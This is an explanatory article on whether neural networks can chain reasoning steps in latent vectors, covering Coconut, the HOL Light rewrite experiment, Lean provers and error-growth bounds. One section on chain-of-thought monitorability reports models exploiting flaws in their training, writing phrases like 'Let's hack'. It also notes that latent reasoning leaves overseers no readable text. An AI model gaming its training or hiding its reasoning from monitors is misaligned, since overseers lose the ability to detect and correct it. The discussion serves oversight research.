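# Multi-step reasoning in latent space: whether neural networks can chain predicted steps without decoding them

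## Embeddings, hidden states and written reasoning

In latent reasoning, a neural network computes in several steps and carries each intermediate result forward as a list of numbers, without ever converting it into words, formulas or images. In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, by contrast, a language model writes its intermediate steps as text before giving an answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space* (Lee, Szegedy and colleagues at Google Research, 2019) reported an early direct test of whether a network could follow a series of changes to a theorem without access to the intermediate formulas.

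Most later work concerns language models. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives two motives for reasoning in latent space: many words in a written solution, such as "so" and "the", serve grammar and add little to the result, and a fixed vocabulary forces some loss of information. The drawback, according to the survey, is that nobody can observe the steps directly, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or exploiting some correlation between questions and answers.

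### Vectors of fixed length

A vector here is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is the length of the list. An embedding is a vector that a network has learned to use in place of an object, such as a word, a chess position or a theorem. The individual numbers have no preset meaning. Training adjusts them until the vectors are useful for the task.

A lookup table is enough to embed words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words such as "ing" and "pre". Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write the table as a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model embeds a token by looking up its column. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many of the experiments use, each column has 768 numbers (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*).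 The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the table holds about 38 million numbers, close to a third of the model's 124 million parameters (the values set during training).

No table could list every formula, because there are infinitely many. Lee and colleagues instead treat a formula as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, and compute 1,024 numbers for every node. At each of the 1,024 positions, the network then keeps the largest number that any node has there. The result is always 1,024 numbers, however many nodes the formula has.

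Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights. The designers choose the matrix's shape before training, so the vector's length must stay fixed to match it. At 32 bits per number, a vector of 1,024 numbers holds 32,768 bits, or four kilobytes, but a formula can be any length. Some different formulas must therefore share a vector, and the training task largely determines which differences between formulas the vectors preserve.

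Latent space is the set of all vectors that a network can use internally at a given point. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the space of tokens, which people can read. A single number in a latent vector usually doesn't correspond to anything a person could name.

### From tokens to a hidden state and back

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens of its input together. A transformer first turns each token into its embedding and adds a vector that marks the token's position. Ten tokens give ten vectors, so a longer text has a larger representation, although each vector stays the same length.

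The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which lets every position draw on the others. For each position, the layer computes a "query" vector, along with a "key" vector for each position it may draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a relevance score, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of other vectors, called "values". In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After attention, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In GPT-2 it has 768 numbers at every layer, the same as an embedding.

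A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in one output. To get that output, the model takes the hidden state at the last position of the last layer, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

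*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

The model then draws one token from this distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. The model appends the new token to the input and begins the next forward pass. Phuong and Hutter give pseudocode for the whole procedure, including training, in fewer than 50 lines.

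Decoding turns a vector back into something outside the network, such as a token, a formula or an image. In a language model, this greatly reduces the information, because one choice among 50,000 tokens carries fewer than 16 bits, whereas *h* has 768 numbers. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, decoding keeps only the chosen word, even if the hidden state represented several plausible next steps or doubt about which was right.

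That is slightly too strong, because a good deal of information survives in earlier hidden states, which attention at later positions can still draw on. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace the possible routes through a transformer and find that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the written token. If the first layers are to start from a partial result that the last layers worked out, the model has to write that result down.

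### One sum, two routes

Chen and colleagues draw written and latent reasoning side by side, using a problem about Natalia whose answer is 72. One such problem asks how many clips she sells altogether if she sells 48 in April and half as many in May.

A model that uses a chain of thought might write "half of 48 is 24", then "48 + 24 = 72", then the answer. Generating each token takes one forward pass. Once the model has written 24, the embedding of that token is part of the input to every later pass, so the model can use it in the addition. Anyone can read the 24, and anyone with access to the model can change it. If they replace it with 20, a model that relies on its own text will answer 68.

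The latent route removes the writing. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built the best-known version, which they call Coconut. A special marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. The model runs a forward pass and arrives at a hidden state *h*, as before, but it draws no token. It places *h* itself where the embedding of the next token would have gone, and runs again. Hao and colleagues call a hidden state used in this way a continuous thought. The whole change comes down to one line. Writing *e* for the next input vector:

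- with written reasoning, *e* = the embedding of the token just drawn
- with latent reasoning, *e* = *h*

The substitution is possible because the two vectors have the same length. Their numbers also need to be roughly similar in size, and a final normalization step in the model keeps those in *h* from growing too large. Some later methods pass *h* through a small extra network first. After several latent steps, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary writing, and it produces 72. The model usually takes fewer latent steps than it would have written tokens, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) makes this part of its definition.

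The token 24 never appears between the question and the answer. The procedure doesn't determine whether the first continuous thought represents 24, 24 together with other candidates, or something with no counterpart in how people do arithmetic.

Coconut adds its steps along the sequence, with one new position for each thought. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from methods that add steps through the layers, where the model runs some of its layers several times at the same position before producing a token.

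### The question stated formally

Let *x* be an object such as a formula, and let *R* be a true step, an operation that turns *x* into the next formula. An encoder *E* turns objects into vectors. A learned step *F* takes one vector and predicts the next. That gives two chains:

- the true chain: *x* → *R*(*x*) → *R*(*R*(*x*)) → …
- the latent chain: *E*(*x*) → *F*(*E*(*x*)) → *F*(*F*(*E*(*x*))) → …

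After *k* steps, the true chain has reached *Rᵏ*(*x*) and the latent chain has reached *Fᵏ*(*E*(*x*)). The question is whether *Fᵏ*(*E*(*x*)) stays close enough to *E*(*Rᵏ*(*x*)) to be useful, and up to what *k*.

Lee and colleagues set up their experiment in this form. In one of their examples, the true step applies the rule *x*² = *x* · *x* to the formula 3² = *z*, which gives 3 · 3 = *z*. The learned step takes the vector for 3² = *z* and a vector for the rule, and should return a vector near the one for 3 · 3 = *z*. When there are several rules to choose from, both *R* and *F* take the chosen rule as a second input. If *F*(*E*(*x*)) equalled *E*(*R*(*x*)) exactly for every *x*, chains of any length would be exact too. A trained network only approximates this, and from the second step onward *F* starts from its own imperfect output, so errors can build up.

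Without *R*, the question would be trivial, because every deep network passes vectors from layer to layer without decoding them and so, in a weak sense, runs latent chains. To say that a chain of vectors carries out steps of *reasoning*, we need some account of what the steps are.

Language models fit the scheme loosely because a problem can have more than one correct chain of steps. Natalia's total can be computed as 48 + 24 or as 48 × 1.5, which skips the 24, so there is no single true chain to compare with. Attention adds a further complication, because each latent step in a model like Coconut can draw on the question and all the earlier thoughts, not just the latest vector.

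### Where the cases differ

People use "reasoning in latent space" to describe systems that have little in common. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves by predicting one hidden state from another. MuZero differs from both the theorem experiment and Coconut in nearly every respect.

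| | Lee and colleagues (theorems) | Schrittwieser and colleagues (MuZero) | Hao and colleagues (Coconut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The researchers, who supply the rules | A search procedure, which proposes moves | The network, though the researchers usually fix how many |
| Training | Single steps | Chains of five steps | Chains that gradually replace written steps |
| Output at intermediate steps | None needed | Move probabilities, a value and a reward, but no board or screen | None needed |
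| Test of success | Distance to the true vector, and correct predictions from it | Strength of play | Right answers |

A network does less of the reasoning when the steps are supplied, because it only has to work out what a formula becomes under a given rule. Finding the rule that leads to a proof is a search problem. A network could be excellent at applying rules without being able to search for them, so results on supplied steps are evidence only about applying rules.

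How a network was trained affects what its success or failure shows. A network trained only on single steps gets no correction for errors that show up four steps later, so if its chains stay accurate anyway, the vectors must carry more than the training directly required. If the chains fail, the cause may be the training, and the failure is then little evidence about latent chains in general. A network trained on whole chains can learn any route that ends in the right answer, so a right answer leaves doubt about which steps it took. Cui and colleagues therefore divide latent methods by how closely training constrains the intermediate vectors. In what they call weak supervision, the training signal comes mainly from the final result, while strong supervision also requires each vector to match some part of a written solution.

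Reasoning that a model never decodes is different from reasoning that a company does not show. A developer can hide a chain of thought from its users, but the text still exists, and the developer's own staff and software can read it. A continuous thought is a vector that was never text. Researchers can still multiply it by the vocabulary matrix to see which tokens score highest, as Hao and colleagues do to inspect their model. That list is the researchers' interpretation, and the model computes its next step from the vector itself, whereas in written reasoning the next forward pass takes the written token as input.

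The last distinction is between predicting a vector close to the true one and getting the right answer, since neither guarantees the other. If an encoder gave every formula the same vector, predictions could match perfectly, but the vectors would carry no information about the formulas. A distance is therefore informative only when compared with the typical distance between unrelated objects. A predicted vector can also be far from the true one and still yield the right answer, if the answer does not depend on the part that is wrong. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require MuZero's hidden states to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. The states only have to support good predictions of moves, values and rewards.

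### Why people read a model's reasoning

Written reasoning also helps people oversee AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that typically one AI system monitors another by reading its actions and the text of its reasoning. That text can reveal a plan that the actions alone do not. For example, Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack". The text is never a complete record, but any sufficiently long calculation in a transformer has to pass through it at some point. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call monitorability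 a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They write that OpenAI has so far relied partly on the chain of thought to achieve it. Undecoded steps leave no such text. In Natalia's problem, a monitor of the latent route would have the question, a few lists of 768 numbers and the answer, 72.

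## Four rewrite steps on embedded theorems: the 2019 HOL Light experiment

In theorem provers that use neural networks, the network usually suggests the next step of a proof and conventional software carries it out on the actual formulas. Lee and colleagues asked whether the network could also carry out the steps, which would let a prover sketch a whole proof in vectors and return to the formulas only to check it. They tested one part of that idea by measuring how much usable information about a theorem remained after several rewrite steps in latent space.

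### What counts as a rewrite

HOL Light is a proof assistant, a program in which people build proofs that the computer checks. The user states a goal and applies commands called tactics, each of which replaces the goal with a list of subgoals. When the list is empty, the proof is complete. Lee and colleagues used only one tactic, the rewrite. It takes a theorem in the form of an equation and replaces any parts of the goal that match the left side with the right side. In the earlier example, 3² = *z* became 3 · 3 = *z* because 3² matches the left side of *x*² = *x* · *x* when *x* is 3. Rewriting 3² = *z* with *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* does nothing because the goal has no plus sign.

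The tactic keeps rewriting until nothing more matches, so one step in the experiment can contain several replacements. Sometimes the rewriting never ends, or the formula grows too large. Lee and colleagues count a rewrite as successful only if it finishes within the time limit and returns a formula different from the original.

Their theorems come from HOList, a database and test environment built on HOL Light. It holds 19,591 theorems and definitions from fields such as topology, calculus and measure theory, with 11,655 used for training, 3,668 for validation and 3,620 for testing. A few hundred entries are in none of these sets. To make training examples, the researchers tried to rewrite each training theorem *T* with theorems *P* that come before it in the database, an ordering that prevents circular arguments. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2020, Lee and colleagues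 reported 115 million possible pairs, of which 1.6 million, or about one in 70, gave successful rewrites.

### Three networks

The 2019 design has three networks, named σ, ω and α.

**σ predicts whether a rewrite will succeed.** It has two encoders, one for the theorem *T* and one for the rule *P*. Both are graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes of a formula's graph, here for 16 rounds, before pooling the nodes into one vector. A small network then combines the two vectors and outputs a probability *s*. If *y* is 1 for a rewrite that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

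−*y* log *s* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)

The loss is about 0.11 when a successful rewrite is given a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is given 0.1. The encoder for *T* is called γ, and its vectors make up the latent space *L*.

**ω predicts the result as well.** It has the same general structure and its own encoders, with a larger combining network. One output is again the probability of success. The other, *e*′, is a prediction of the vector that γ would give the rewritten formula. Writing *R*(*T*, *P*) for that formula, the loss for this output is the squared distance

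‖*e*′(*T*, *P*) − γ(*R*(*T*, *P*))‖²

It applies only to successful rewrites, because a failed one has no new formula to embed.

**α translates between the two spaces.** ω has its own encoder, γ′, whose vectors lie in a separate 1,024-dimensional space, *L*′. ω takes a vector from *L*′ but outputs one in *L*, so it cannot use its output as its next input. α learns to produce γ′(*T*) from γ(*T*) without seeing the formula.

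A single shared space would have made α unnecessary, and Lee and colleagues expected it to perform better too. They kept the spaces separate for control, because σ, trained in advance for a single task, gave them a fixed standard for judging the predicted vectors.

### The latent chain beside the formal one

Once the networks are trained, the latent chain needs only the starting theorem and the rules. In the formal chain, HOL Light applies the same rules.

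| | Formal chain | Latent chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *T*₁ | *l*₁′ = γ′(*T*₁) |
| Rewrite with *P*₁ | *T*₂ = *R*(*T*₁, *P*₁) | *l*₂ = *e*′(*l*₁′, *P*₁) |
| Translate | | *l*₂′ = α(*l*₂) |
| Rewrite with *P*₂ | *T*₃ = *R*(*T*₂, *P*₂) | *l*₃ = *e*′(*l*₂′, *P*₂) |
| Translate | | *l*₃′ = α(*l*₃) |
| Rewrite with *P*₃ | *T*₄ = *R*(*T*₃, *P*₃) | *l*₄ = *e*′(*l*₃′, *P*₃) |

If every prediction were perfect, *l*₄ would equal γ(*T*₄). The networks never receive *T*₂, *T*₃ or *T*₄ during the chain, so the formula being rewritten passes from step to step only as a vector. For the rules, ω embeds *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ directly from the full theorems.

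### Scoring a vector without decoding it

The experiment has no decoder to turn *l*₄ back into a formula, so Lee and colleagues use σ to predict from this vector which of many candidate rules would rewrite the formula it is supposed to represent. They get the correct answers by trying the same rules on the true *T*₄ in HOL Light.

The 3² = *z* example shows why this is a sensible test. After the rewrite to 3 · 3 = *z*, the rule about squares no longer matches anything, and rules about products now can. If the vector still represented 3² = *z*, σ would make wrong predictions about both. However, the test can't detect errors in parts of the formula that don't affect which rules apply.

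The performance measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. If every pair scoring above some threshold counts as a predicted success, the ROC curve plots the share of real successes caught against the share of failures wrongly included, for every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For example, if two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failures score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the success scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

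A score of 0.5 is too easy to beat here, because some theorems rewrite many formulas and most rewrite very few. A network could do well by favouring the popular rules and ignoring *T*. Lee and colleagues therefore include two baselines. In the random baseline, they give σ the vector of an unrelated theorem, so that only the rule carries useful information. The usage baseline is harder to beat. It uses no network and ranks the rules by how many theorems in the database each one rewrites, which Lee and colleagues describe as the best prediction possible without looking at *T*.

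To get test formulas at each depth, the researchers started with the validation theorems and rewrote them repeatedly. For each new round, they drew 2,000 formulas at random from the previous round and tried 200 random rules on each.

### Separating distribution shift from prediction error

A low score after four steps could have two quite different causes. The predicted vector might be wrong. Or σ might be bad at judging formulas that have gone through four rewrites, even when it receives the correct vector, because its training contained only theorems from the original database. The second problem is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it now receives. Lee and colleagues plot three curves that help to tell the two apart:

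| Curve | Vector given to σ after *k* rewrites |
|---|---|
| True | Computed directly from the true formula |
| One-step | Predicted from the true formula one rewrite earlier |
| Multi-step | Predicted through all *k* rewrites from the original theorem |

The True curve involves no predicted vectors, so if it falls as *k* grows, the cause must lie in σ or in the formulas themselves. The other curves add prediction error to this. The total loss of AUC is then a sum of three differences:

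True(0) − Multi(*k*) = [True(0) − True(*k*)] + [True(*k*) − One(*k*)] + [One(*k*) − Multi(*k*)]

The first bracket is the effect of distribution shift on σ. The second is the degradation from a single prediction. The third is the further degradation from starting that prediction with an imperfect vector instead of a true formula. It is zero at *k* = 1 because the one-step and multi-step procedures are the same there.

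The separation is imperfect. ω was also trained only on original theorems, so part of the middle bracket comes from distribution shift too, here in the network that makes the prediction. The last bracket includes α's errors. The design is still useful, because the multi-step curve alone would make the latent chain look worse than it is.

In their discussion, Lee and colleagues explain the curves the other way round, linking the fall of the multi-step curve to the lack of training on rewritten formulas and the True curve to accumulated error. This looks like a slip, since the True curve uses no predicted vectors and so cannot measure prediction error.

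The paper reports the results as plots. Predictions of rewrite success were significantly worse after four latent steps than after one, but still much better than the random baseline. The predicted vectors also drifted away from the true ones as the chain got longer, but they stayed significantly closer to them than the vectors of two randomly chosen theorems are to each other.

### Nine steps in the published version

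For the ICLR version, Lee and colleagues merged σ and ω into one network with a single space for theorems, which removed the need for α. This created a problem that the 2019 design had avoided. When the same encoder produces both the starting vector and the target, training can reduce the distance between prediction and target by making all the vectors tiny. The encoder quickly learned to map most formulas to nearly the same point.

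To fix this, the researchers stopped the distance loss from adjusting the encoder through the target, so training could reduce the loss only by moving the prediction toward the target. They also added a little random noise (standard deviation 0.001) to the theorem vectors during training. With these changes, they ran the chain for nine steps. By the ninth step, the predictions had become somewhat worse but were still much better than the random baseline.

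Lee and colleagues suggest that a network trained on slightly wrong vectors learns to tolerate its own slightly wrong predictions, so errors accumulate more slowly. This fits the results, in which the advantage of training with noise grew with each step. The version with noise also did better than the three-network design on the same test. Four steps was therefore not a limit on latent chains in general.

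### How strong an indicator?

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues call the experiment "a strong indicator for the feasibility of deduction in latent space in general", citing the variety of mathematics in the database.

The training setup also supports the claim, because the networks trained only on single rewrites of theorems from the original database. They never trained on theorems that had already been rewritten or on chains of rewrites. Training on either would probably have improved the results, so the curves are better read as a lower bound on what this kind of network can do.

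But the experiment leaves out much of what "deduction" means. The researchers supplied the rewrites, drawn at random, so no chain was directed toward a proof, and none found one. A latent chain could still save time in a search by estimating where a sequence of rewrites leads before HOL Light runs it. Since the rules are ordinary theorems, a prover could then replay the promising sequences and check them exactly, without decoding a vector. The experiment doesn't test whether the estimates are good enough for that.

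The rewrite tactic also suits a chain of single vectors because it turns one formula into one other formula. Other tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proof. To use these tactics, a latent prover would have to predict several vectors from one and keep track of them, which ω cannot do.

Lee and colleagues did not plot a baseline in which σ receives the vector of the original theorem, with no latent steps. This baseline might do rather well, because a rewrite often changes only a small part of a formula, and most of the rules that applied before may still apply afterwards. We would need its score to know how much of the multi-step curve comes from tracking the changes.

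The published version partly answers this with a test on pairs of rewrites in which the first changes whether the second is possible. The network correctly scored cases where a rule failed on the original theorem but worked after another rewrite, which an unchanged vector would not be expected to do. When the first rewrite made a rule stop working, the network often scored it as if it still worked. Lee and colleagues suspect errors in the training labels, because they had saved computation by counting many untested pairs as failures, and some of those would have succeeded. Whatever the cause, the vectors captured which rewrites had become possible better than which had become impossible. In a proof search, that would lead to wasted attempts at rewrites that no longer apply.

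The experiment is good evidence that a vector can carry useful information about a formula through several known changes, but it is weak evidence about deduction in general.

### Six operations instead of one

Valentino, Meadows and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Operational Mathematical Derivations in Latent Space*, studied the same question using six mathematical operations instead of the rewrite: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, differentiation and integration. For instance, adding *z* to *u* + cos(log(−*z* + *o*)) gives *z* + *u* + cos(log(−*z* + *o*)), and differentiating the original expression with respect to *u* gives 1. They used SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to generate 61,000 starting expressions with two to five variables each, and 1.7 million single steps from them.

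Each operation has its own learned vector **t**. Valentino and colleagues compared two ways of combining it with the vector of the starting expression, **e**ₓ, to predict the vector of the result, **e**ᵧ:

- **Projection** joins **t** and **e**ₓ end to end and passes them through one linear layer, whose output should be close to **e**ᵧ.
- **Translation** multiplies each number in **e**ₓ by a learned factor, written as a diagonal matrix **T**, and trains **Te**ₓ to be close to **e**ᵧ + **t**.

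They tried both with five types of encoder. Two were graph networks, as in the HOL Light experiment. The other three were a convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that takes in a sequence one symbol at a time). These three read the expression as a sequence of LaTeX symbols. To prevent collapse, they trained the model to place each prediction closer to its own result than to other results in the same batch.

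In the single-step test, models ranked 24 candidate results, four of them correct. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which a correct result came first, and random ranking would achieve about 17%. The LSTM with translation scored 96.7% when the wrong candidates came from applying other operations to the same expression, and 94.6% when they came from applying the same operation to other expressions. Some of the projection models had much more trouble telling operations apart, and the worst, a transformer, scored 46.3%.

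To test chains of steps, Valentino and colleagues fed each prediction back in as the next starting vector, for up to six steps. The models had again trained only on single steps. They had to pick the one correct result out of five, so chance was 20%. Most models still did significantly better than chance after six steps. The best, again the LSTM with translation, picked the correct result up to 50% of the time (Hit@1), about 15 points above the best projection model.

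The graph networks lost accuracy faster along the chain than the sequence models did. This is slightly at odds with the HOL Light results, which come entirely from graph networks, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly. Graph networks did better on a different test, in which models trained on expressions with two variables had to handle longer ones.

One limit on what the six-step figure can show is that the operation vector specifies "add" but not what to add. Each step therefore has several correct results, and the prediction can at best land near the whole group. After six such steps, the model is identifying the right family of expressions rather than computing a particular one.

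The other limit is that each step only scales the numbers in the vector and shifts them by a fixed amount. The scalings give the same product in any order, so swapping two operations can change the prediction only by an offset that is the same for every starting expression. In mathematics, the effect of order depends on the expression. Differentiating *f* and then multiplying by *x* gives *xf*′, but multiplying first gives *f* + *xf*′, and the difference is *f* itself. The encoder would have to arrange its space so that this varying difference becomes a constant offset. It may manage that approximately over a narrow range of expressions, but it would be difficult for longer chains.

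### Later tests on formal proof

Since then, research on formal proof has mostly moved to language models and to Lean, a newer proof assistant. Strong provers tend to write out much of their reasoning. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad that produces a chain of thought, informal comments and Lean code together. The chain of thought is hidden but is ordinary text. It is unavailable at later steps, but the comments remain and give the model access to some of its earlier thinking. The developers had to enforce comments early in training, but later the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep them throughout the output.

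Learned vectors have kept a smaller role, helping to choose which steps Lean carries out. *3D-Prover* (2024) describes a filter that represents each candidate tactic by a vector reflecting how the proof assistant is likely to respond, then keeps a varied selection of promising tactics. With this filter, an existing prover solved a larger share of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test set.

A more direct test of latent prediction had a less encouraging result. In *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, Choudhary (2026) trained a network on about 250,000 recorded Lean steps to predict the vector of the next proof state from the current state and a tactic. Given the true next state and 16 alternatives from the same theorem, the network ranked the true one first 50.2% of the time. A comparison network, trained mainly to tell true next states from false ones, did so 31.6% of the time, and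 an untrained network 7.1%. This would count as a clear success for a single step by the standards of the HOL Light experiment.

Choudhary then used the network to guide a real search. An existing language model proposed tactics, Lean executed them, and the search used the network's scores to choose which state to explore next. Each score measured the similarity between the predicted vector and the vector of the state that Lean actually produced. Over three training runs, the search solved an average of 282.3 theorems out of 987. It solved 308 when states were ordered by the language model's confidence instead, and an average of 303.7 even with the untrained network.

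In Choudhary's experiment, accurately predicting what a step does was not enough to choose good steps, probably because a step can be easy to predict without bringing the proof any closer. Choudhary notes that the network may also have met unfamiliar states during the search, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The finding bears directly on the HOL Light claim, because all the evidence for that claim was about prediction. Choudhary tested only single-step predictions, so the result doesn't show whether predicting further ahead would help.

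Distance in a learned space may also be a poor guide to progress. In *Representing Lean Proofs as Trajectories in Latent Space*, Samoylov and Vosoughi (2026) gave each step of 13,517 Lean proofs a vector based on the change it made, and traced each proof as a path. Paths averaged 1.30 in length for two-step proofs and 7.07 for proofs of five or more steps, but the straight-line distance from first step to last barely changed, from 1.30 to 1.34. Longer proofs wound around more within a region of similar size. The pattern is tentative because only 606 proofs had five or more steps. The vectors also came from real proof states, so the study involved no latent chaining.

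Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested a chain before building a Lean prover for problems with many exact numbers. They gave a language model with 135 million parameters a state and an operation, such as a permutation, to apply repeatedly, and had it report the final state. When the model passed the intermediate states along as continuous vectors, accuracy was between 1% and 6% beyond two steps. When it converted them into discrete tokens in a suitable format and was trained on a curriculum of graded difficulty, accuracy was 100% at every length from 1 to 16 steps. With the same amount of training, the curriculum alone left accuracy near zero. The token format alone needed about three to four times as much training before it began to work.

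Zhou and Li's result seems to contradict the nine successful steps in HOL Light, but the tests required different levels of precision. Lee and colleagues needed a vector good enough to rank rules better than chance, which an imprecise vector can do. Zhou and Li needed the exact state, which leaves little room for error. Their result also comes from one small model with a fixed amount of training, so it does not rule out continuous chains elsewhere.

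In Zhou and Li's prover, the model chooses one operation at a time from a fixed list, and a conventional program does the arithmetic and returns the exact result, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the state. In an early version, the model received this result one step late. It solved 117 of 218 problems, and in all 101 failures the first mistake came at the last step. With the current result available at each decision, it solved 191.

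## How errors grow along a chain, and what writing a step down changes

Each step of a latent chain starts from a prediction that is already slightly wrong. How far the chain can run depends largely on how much new error each step adds and whether it amplifies or shrinks existing error, both of which change when the model writes a step down.

### The basic bound

Let *eₖ* be the distance between the latent chain and the true chain after *k* steps. Suppose a learned step *F* maps every true vector to within ε of the next true vector. Suppose also that *F* has Lipschitz constant *L*, meaning that the distance between its outputs for any two vectors is at most *L* times the distance between those vectors.

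At the next step, *F* starts from a vector that is off by *eₖ*. Its output is therefore at most *Leₖ* away from what it would have produced from the true vector, and that output would itself have been within ε of the right result. By the triangle inequality, the total error is no more than the sum:

*eₖ₊₁* ≤ *Leₖ* + ε

If the chain starts from an exact vector, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + *L*ε after two and ε + *L*ε + *L*²ε after three. Adding up the series gives

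*eₖ* ≤ ε(*Lᵏ* − 1)/(*L* − 1), or *k*ε when *L* = 1

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version that also covers steps with random outcomes. They showed that the bound is tight for linear steps without randomness.

The table gives the bound for ε = 0.05, on a scale where 1.0 is the typical distance between the vectors of two unrelated objects.

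| | 4 steps | 9 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| *L* = 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| *L* = 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 9.3 |

With *L* = 0.8, the bound never exceeds 0.25, however long the chain is. With *L* = 1.2, it soon becomes too large to guarantee that the prediction is closer to the truth than a random vector would be. Halving ε would delay that by only about four steps. The three rows are still close together after four steps, so a short test gives little indication of how a long chain will behave.

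### Why the bound is a ceiling

The bound assumes that at every step *F* makes its largest possible error, the new error points the same way as the old one, and both lie in the direction that *F* stretches most. Real errors partly cancel. If *L* = 1 and each step adds an independent random error of size 0.05, the typical error after 20 steps is 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22, instead of 1.0. But a trained network may repeat the same bias at every step, which would bring the total closer to the bound. An error as large as 9.3 may be impossible, because many networks keep their vectors within a limited region.

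The direction of an error can matter a lot. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a step that turns the pair (*a*, *b*) into (0.9*a* + 5*b*, 0.9*b*). An error of 1 in *b* grows to just over 5 in one step. But the error in *b* shrinks by a tenth each step, so it adds less and less to *a*. The total error peaks at about 19 after nine or ten steps and is below its original size by step 55. Assuming the worst one-step growth at each of ten steps would give an upper bound of about 13 million.

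The same paper reports this pattern in looped transformers, language models that run one block of layers several times. The worst one-step stretch was above 1 in every case tested, yet small disturbances eventually died out.

### Steps that are simply right or wrong

A different model suits chains whose steps are either right or wrong. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no later step repairs a mistake, a chain of *k* steps is right with probability *pᵏ*. At *p* = 0.99, this probability is 96% after 4 steps, 82% after 20 and 37% after 100.

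*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which a chain's success rate falls to *s* as ln *s*/ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of one half, this is about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and 693 when *p* = 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step can allow a chain ten times as long.

The *pᵏ* model fits written arithmetic, where 25 is as wrong as 250 if the answer should be 24. For vectors, a small error may still be acceptable, so the distance bound fits better. We can connect the two by asking how much error the final answer tolerates. If it tolerates an error of 0.5, the figures above guarantee a right answer for any number of steps when *L* = 0.8, for ten steps when *L* = 1, and for six when *L* = 1.2. So a drifting vector can give perfect answers for several steps and then fail on nearly every problem, and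 nobody could predict this from its accuracy on the first step.

*Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tolerance to derive a maximum useful length for written reasoning. When steps amplify errors, that length grows only with the logarithm of the tolerance. However, the derivation treats written reasoning as a noisy vector passed from step to step, so it leaves out what happens when the model chooses a token.

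The independence assumption often fails too. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words appeared one per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, about 86% of runs would have been error-free. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include more wrong totals, the models made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models were affected too.

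### What choosing a token removes

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that written reasoning has a built-in form of error correction. Suppose that in Natalia's problem a model scores the token 24 at 5.0 and the token 25 at 3.0, and a little noise changes the scores to 4.7 and 3.2. At temperature zero, the model writes 24 with or without the noise, so the next forward pass receives the same embedding. In latent reasoning, the next pass receives the vector with the noise still in it.

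Zou and colleagues prove that if noise never changes which token scores highest, the written chain ends in the same place as it would without noise. This follows almost directly from the definition. The result also requires that noise enter only at the scores. Noise from the middle layers can still reach later positions through attention, even when the token is right.

Their theorem about latent chains is a statistical version of the error recursion. It assumes that each vector depends only on the one before it, that the step stretches distances by at most *L*, and that every step adds independent random noise with variance *σ*² in each of *d* dimensions. Starting from an exact vector, the expected squared error after *M* steps is then

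*dσ*²(1 − *L*²ᴹ)/(1 − *L*²), or *Mdσ*² when *L* = 1

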